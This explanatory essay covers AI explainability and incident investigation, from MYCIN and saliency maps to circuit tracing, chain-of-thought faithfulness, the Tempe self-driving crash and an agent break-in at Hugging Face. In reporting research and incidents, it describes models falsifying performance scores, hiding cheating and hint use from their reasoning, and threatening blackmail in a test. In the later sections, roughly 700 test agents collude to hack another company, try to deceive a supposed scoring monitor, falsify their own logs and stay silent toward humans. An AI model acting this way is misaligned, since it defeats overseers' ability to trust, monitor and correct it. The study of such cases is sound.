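The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide that predates the latest changes to the Act, says the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the AI system. The duty also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and the law firm Cobalt includes assessing creditworthiness among these.

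In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, so the right in that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

This provision's effect before December 2027 is less clear. The postponed provisions include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no such system yet. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other provisions by name but not this one. Under the guide, lenders are also expected to base their explanations on instructions from the system's supplier, but the supplier's duty to provide those instructions has been postponed.

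Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A bank that installs a credit model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Its customers would still have the right CK relied on, as long as no person took a real part in the decision.

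## How are AI systems explained, and how well do the methods work?

Much early AI followed rules that people could easily read. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. They worked out its several hundred if-then rules with medical experts, and users could question it about its reasoning, much as an engineer examines ordinary software.

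### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it searched for rules that could identify it, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, which became new goals. It prompted the doctor with questions along the way.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category, and printed the rule it was using. It had already established three of the rule's conditions, including the organism's rod shape. Under the rule, if the infection also came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) for a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN gave the next goal up, to identify the organism.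 The doctor could also type HOW to ask where a fact had come from. For one laboratory result, MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

MYCIN could answer questions because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried, and the condition on which each unsuccessful rule had failed. Programmers built the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN could print a new rule in English without anyone writing an explanation. In Creel's terms, the record gave the doctor run transparency. The design nearly guaranteed that the explanations were faithful, because MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran.

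Clancey (2019), who worked on MYCIN, recalls that the team used its explanations every day to improve the rules. But Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, notes that long chains of rules were hard to follow, and that the most difficult faults came from unexpected interactions between rules. The explanations also left out ordinary program code, such as the part that listed possible drugs.

### What the rules left out

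Clancey found a deeper gap when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he points out that the rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who doesn't know the reason cannot tell when to break the rule, as one might to save a child who would otherwise die.

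Other conditions had little to do with medicine. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but in the printed rule, age and alcoholism looked like the same kind of evidence. The order of the questions could also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered rule 535 before rule 543.

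When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed in and followed, many could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. For 40 rules about meningitis, the team wrote a program that linked each rule to a step in the usual course of an infection. For example, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and also makes a patient more vulnerable. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such accounts "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. An engineer has the same problem after tracing a half-second delay to its requirement without learning why anyone chose half a second.

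### Heat maps that hardly depended on the network

A neural network has no written rules to show as an explanation, so in the 2010s image-recognition researchers often used saliency maps. These are heat maps meant to highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely. Some maps did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation looked almost the same as before. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would without any training.

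Sara Hooker and colleagues tried a different test the following year. They deleted the pixels a method ranked as most important, retrained the network on the damaged pictures, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Without retraining, the network might have lost accuracy just because it had never seen pictures with missing pixels. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

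Even a heat map that highlights the right place may explain little. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues discussed a chest X-ray with a heat map for pneumonia that covered much of one part of a lung. A doctor could not tell from the map whether the network had responded to the disease, the edge of the heart or some quirk of the image. She might assume it had used whatever she would have looked for herself.

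### From Dallas to Austin

Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain a neural network by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. One of the most detailed attempts is circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

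The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a replacement network to imitate the layers that contain them, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

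Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested the imitation on a smaller model with 18 layers. When features replaced the original neurons, the most likely next word or fragment matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test covered only prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for the imitation's errors, so that its output matches the original's exactly. The correction has no interpretation, and the two models may still reach the same output by different steps.

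**Drawing the graph.** The researchers then calculate how much each feature contributes to the others. A contribution is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its link to the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a link of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes

3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

A feature for naming a capital might contribute another 1.2, bringing the total to 2.7. The "Austin" feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. The contributions can be added like this only because the researchers hold some other parts of the model fixed, including attention, which moves information from one word's position to another's. The graph therefore shows what information moved but doesn't explain why.

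Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program typically removes about nine-tenths of the features while keeping about 80% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

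**Checking it.** The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model continues with something other than a capital |
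| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

These are counterfactual tests inside the model. An explanation of this kind is faithful if changing a part of the model has the effect the explanation predicts. The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence, because a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have produced it. Some of the other agreement between graph and model is weaker evidence, because the researchers' method of making changes guarantees that certain internal effects match the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

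### How far circuit tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A researcher who wants to show that two-step reasoning exists can choose a prompt that works, but someone who has to explain a particular harmful answer cannot choose the prompt and, on that estimate, would usually not get a satisfying explanation.

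Researchers can test such methods more strictly on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. Anthropic trained one to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, and penalised it for mentioning this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their test prompts formatted as conversations, but in only one of 100 without that format. One supposed bias was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

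The same features explained another habit, recommending chocolate in soup, less well because it relied mainly on other routes that training had built for recipes. The researchers already knew about the planted goal, which made the relevant features easier to recognise. They warn that if a dangerous model had a fault nobody knew about, there would be "a significant chance we just missed the problem".

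Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available to outsiders for use on models whose weights are public. The weights of Anthropic's own large models are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check the results on Claude.

### Reading words from inside the model

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler way to look inside its newer models, called the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues look for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They calculate how a tiny change at one layer would affect the final layer, then average the result over 1,000 texts, because a pattern might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Applied to the model's activity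 at any moment, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The pattern the lens found therefore affected the answer and did not merely accompany it.

They then checked whether other parts of the model's activity would have worked as well. They took the model's full internal pattern for a concept and split it into the part that the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the whole, and the remainder. They repeated the swap in many categories and counted how often the new word became one of the model's five most likely answers:

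| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens's own patterns | 88% |
| The part of the full pattern that the lens could read | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The small readable part therefore mattered far more to the answer than the large remainder. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes similar results for reasoning. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. A single swap of "France" for "China" also changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

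An experiment with a Spanish text showed the limits of the lens. After the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the text, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model evidently used the identity of the language in at least two ways, only one of which depended on the patterns that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues found that these patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment in the vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless.

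The words also need interpretation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model had edited a file of performance scores when it was supposed to improve the system they measured. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values, and "realistic" as it wrote that it would make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but the word could fit several others, and it is much weaker evidence than the swap from "spider" to "ant".

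Other researchers have questioned how meaningful such features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the network used in circuit tracing. On artificial data, the method recovered only about a tenth of the known features. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random features did almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. Guided backpropagation had failed the same kind of check eight years earlier. These findings show that features with sensible labels are poor evidence by themselves, but they do not refute the Dallas result, which rests on changes to the model's answer.

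### What models write about their own reasoning

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, although asking for one is much easier than tracing the computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it ended in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combined, they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

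Many models also write a chain of thought as they work towards an answer. It might be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to produce what comes next. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and rearranged the examples so that the right answer was always (A). This pushed the models towards (A) on new questions, and other changes of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer they had pushed the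 models towards, and only one mentioned the influence.

Models trained to reason at length do better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by cheating. It learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings it mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

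This method can show that an explanation left something out, but not what happened instead. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to fill in part of one case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 (the true value is about 0.76), as if it had calculated this. In the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain of thought led to those instead. On a square root that the model could do, it always reached the correct result, whatever they suggested. The graph did not show why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

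### When a chain of thought is informative

A simple hint is a hard test of whether a chain of thought shows a model's reasoning, because the model can use the hint without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode, and the models almost always wrote out the steps. A chain of thought is therefore more informative about reasoning that the model cannot do without writing it out, which probably includes most long and complicated plans.

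OpenAI reported another encouraging result in March 2026. Researchers asked models to keep certain things out of their chain of thought, for example to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. If models cannot easily control what they write in their chain of thought, they are less likely to hide something from a person who reads it. But the test measures whether models can leave something out when told to, and the models that did not mention the Stanford professor had not been told to leave the professor out.

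Training can also make a model's chain of thought less useful. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model kept cheating but wrote about it less. Developers who want to learn from chains of thought therefore have a reason not to reward or penalise models for what they write there.

Anthropic's July 2026 work also shows how much a model can work out without writing it down. When a model was told to calculate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the model's output contained only the sentence. When the researchers removed the patterns that the lens detects, performance on tasks with several reasoning steps fell almost to zero. If newer models can do more reasoning steps without writing them down, people will be able to learn less from the steps that are written.

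### Changing the input

In the hint experiments, a researcher changed one thing in the question, kept the rest the same and compared the answers. This did not require access to the inside of the model, so anyone who can use a model can do it, including a regulator or a customer.

LIME, a method from 2016, automates the idea. As Preece describes it, a program divides a picture into regions, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results. Take a photograph of a dog in the snow that a network has labelled "wolf", with these invented scores:

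| Visible regions | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.85 |
| Dog only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.15 |

The formula 0.15 + 0.05 × dog + 0.70 × snow fits all four scores, where "dog" and "snow" are each 1 if that region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The snow contributed 14 times as much as the dog. LIME's inventors, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, deliberately trained a network to make this mistake and showed some of its results to 27 students. At first, 10 students trusted the network, but only 3 did after seeing which regions it had used.

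An explanation of this kind is faithful if it correctly predicts how the model will respond to untested changes. The formula above would fail if the network needed snow and pointed ears together, because a simple sum cannot represent that. As with Shapley values, the result also depends on what replaces the missing part. A grey patch in place of the snow may itself affect the network.

Language models add a complication because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a company uses one to choose job applicants for interview. A tester submits the same application 100 times with a gap in employment and 100 times without. The model recommends an interview in 48 runs with the gap and 62 without. If the gap had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 20. If the percentages were the same over 1,000 runs of each version, chance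 would be a very unlikely explanation. The tester would then know that the gap matters for this application, but not whether it matters for others or how the model uses it.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it acted as an email assistant and found evidence that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. A tester who could only change the emails would have had to guess which details made them look artificial, and could not have been sure of removing them all.

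## How are incidents involving AI investigated?

Investigators have to start from one event and the records that survive it, while researchers who test a model can choose the question and repeat it as often as they like. Two investigations were unusually detailed, one into a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the other into a group of AI agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026.

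### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

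Uber's software had stored what the sensors detected, how it classified each object, where it expected the object to go, and what it planned to do. Uber gave the NTSB these data and played them back at the investigators' request. The resulting timeline, slightly shortened, shows how the software treated Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
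| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it might still have predicted that she would cross, because it normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path. However, whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It assumed that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow the lane. The sensors had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before the software predicted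 that she would be in the car's path.

A second rule then delayed emergency braking by one second, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

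Uber limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software had predicted the crossing 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had just enough room to stop, but by 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late.

The timeline doesn't show why the classification kept changing. The part of a self-driving car that recognises objects is usually a learned model, and the records contain its labels but no reasons for them. Uber could still fix much of the problem by making the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. After Qantas 72, Airbus had similarly removed a rule for handling false readings before anyone knew where the readings came from. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber,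 which was under investigation, the revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

The rest of the explanation concerns people. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

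The operator's distraction and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions both pass the counterfactual test. Calling the distraction the probable cause and the rule a contributing factor reflects a judgement about who was supposed to prevent the crash. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard, although people are known to be bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

### A break-in during a test

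In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, so they could take actions such as running commands as well as write text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal service, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

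Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff connected the two on 20 July. They found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The three matches together were very unlikely to be a coincidence, although any one of them might have been.

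OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study what the agents had done and why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

### Thirty years of reading in six days

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of words or word fragments. Even at one million each, the transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time.

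They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to warn a human. They explained each passage they picked out and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents summarised the results. The researchers read selected passages themselves but could check only part of the work, because the agents' reports alone ran to well over a thousand pages.

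METR acknowledges that this caused errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had put a harmless-looking label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

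The researchers also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. To test this selection, the researchers took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and attributed another six to agents in the set.

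They did not discover that some agents had falsified their own records until they had the larger set of transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, a command or its result was not what it appeared to be. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. The flight recorders on Qantas 72 missed some of the sensor unit's output, but the investigators of that flight did not have to consider whether the flight computers had altered the recording.

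The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. When they hid known times to test the method, the typical error was 12 seconds. Where an agent had rarely seen a clock, the error could be hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day a project began, but sometimes not which of two agents acted first.

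### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. By its creators' estimate, this is true of about 30–40% of the test's tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out another way to produce the right answers. But in their chains of thought they kept referring to a program that would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such program, yet the agents spent days trying to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

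Earlier accounts had given a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. To examine this, METR had its AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several labels:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
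| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these counts reveal little about which reason mattered more. METR's conclusion depends on a further step, in which an AI analyst picked one main motive for each agent. The analyst picked the scoring program for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels in detail.

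The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Before they attacked Hugging Face, they already had the right answers, and most of their shared projects dealt with the scoring. This would make little sense if solutions had been their only goal. It supports METR's view of the group as a whole, but not the motive assigned to any particular agent. Chains of thought can also omit what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed.

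METR has stronger evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, because many of them wrote this explicitly. One added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone. It also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. That finding is weaker because it depends on AI readers not having overlooked anything.

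### What the outsiders could examine

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR's researchers saw unredacted transcripts and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the period METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

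METR also discloses that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. But unlike a public agency, an investigator that depends on companies to invite it back has a reason to be gentle with them.

The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's report partly explains this. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research model not meant for release, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of this training happened while agents were already using an earlier, unintended message board. That could explain why agents started using the new board so quickly, but METR did not test this explanation. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

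OpenAI's own conduct was also outside the scope. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed under the load, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and repaired it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the messages were. It deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider has reported on why its staff made those decisions. The NTSB devoted much of its Tempe report to that kind of question about Uber.

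### Comparison with an air accident

The Qantas 72 investigation provides a standard for judging both cases:

| | Qantas 72 | Tempe | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Public agency, with company advisers | Public agency, using Uber's data | OpenAI, with outsiders answering agreed questions |
| Evidence | Two flight recorders and the faulty unit | Sensor data, video and the Volvo's own recorders | Messages and transcripts, some incomplete or falsified |
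| Rerunning the event | Simulator with the real control rules | Playback and simulations | METR had no access to the main model |
| Power to demand records | Yes | Yes | No |

In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's figures for the car's movement with data from the Volvo's recorders and found that they agreed, but it had no second source for the classifications. METR could check less, since almost everything it read came from OpenAI. Some evidence from before the attack was also missing. Switching to a fresh copy of the service erased the earlier messages from the live system. OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the old service, which it took offline on 5 July, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

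OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept METR from experimenting on the model, whereas the ATSB could have the Qantas sensor unit tested. To test whether impossible tasks mattered, an investigator with access could restart one agent just before it found the message board, give it a task it could complete, repeat this 100 times, and count how often it still joined the attack. Rerunning the whole incident would be as hard as rerunning a market, because each agent's messages changed what the others did next.

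The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but METR could only ask OpenAI for it. In early August, METR proposed collecting a fuller set of transcripts, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without one because assembling it would take too long. OpenAI provided a nearly complete set after METR warned in its next draft that most of the relevant activity might be missing. The prospect of METR publishing that warning may have partly made up for its lack of legal power.

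Even a public agency that can explain an incident may not have the power to require changes. The NTSB's recommendations to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, included new requirements for companies that test self-driving cars, according to NHTSA's reply (NHTSA, 2020), but the NTSB could not order NHTSA to adopt them. In its covering letter, the NTSB wrote only that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days" (NTSB, 2019).

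### What to keep, and who should investigate

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident reports contain too little information to explain what an agent did. They want developers and the organisations that use their agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools, and to give investigators these records and access to the system on request.

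The Hugging Face case supports the need for logs, access to the system and information about its tools. The logs were the main evidence, though they would have been more useful if they had included exact times and been stored where no agent could alter them. METR lacked access to the system when it could not use the main model. Information about tools mattered because the agents communicated through a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and a transcript of one agent's actions would not be enough to show that other agents could read its messages.

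METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and look into the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would investigate these or at least review the company's findings. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident came close to this ideal for the agents' behaviour, but not for their training.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". It distinguishes studying a single event from comparing many, which can reveal recurring causes. It also cites an attempt to build fault trees by having language models suggest possible causes from incident reports. This could save time, but a report that omits the decisive fact will mislead a model as easily as it misleads a person.

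The laws in force by autumn 2026 mainly require companies to report incidents. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The EU and California definitions both focus on severe harm, such as deaths, so it is debatable whether they cover a break-in that injured nobody. None of these rules guarantees an independent inquiry with a published report, which Annex 13 guarantees for serious air accidents.

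### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

An agent that handles someone's email or medical appointments will leave a log full of private information, much of it about people who never agreed to use the agent. Keeping every log for years would create a new risk of leaks. Air accident investigators can listen to cockpit voice recordings, but rules restrict what anyone may publish from them. Developers could similarly limit access to agent logs by deleting most of them after a fixed time, keeping those connected with an incident, and showing them only to investigators. This works only if someone notices the incident before the logs are deleted. OpenAI, for example, took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July.

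Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI withheld details including how it had trained the main model and how long the agents could run. The outsiders' access to unredacted transcripts shows that a company can show investigators more than it shows the public. But readers then have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was safe to leave out, which is easier when the company did not choose the investigators.

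The $400,000 in computing comes to about $300 per transcript, excluding salaries. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at AI companies, and 50 investigations on this scale would cost $20 million in computing alone. Most incidents will not justify that expense. But reading the records was the most expensive part, and if the developer keeps them, that can wait until someone decides that an incident is serious enough.

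## Does AI pose explanation problems that other systems do not?

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), calls the lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not design the resulting structure. He heads Anthropic, which hopes to gain a commercial advantage from being able to explain its models.

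Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody always chose its purpose and judged it good enough for the job, and others can ask for the reasons behind that judgement. On this view, people who call a system a black box mistake a human decision about how to build and use it for a property of the system itself. For example, it is hard to tell why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular advert, but Kroll regards this as a design choice by a company that is content as long as the adverts make money.

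### Where the two views conflict

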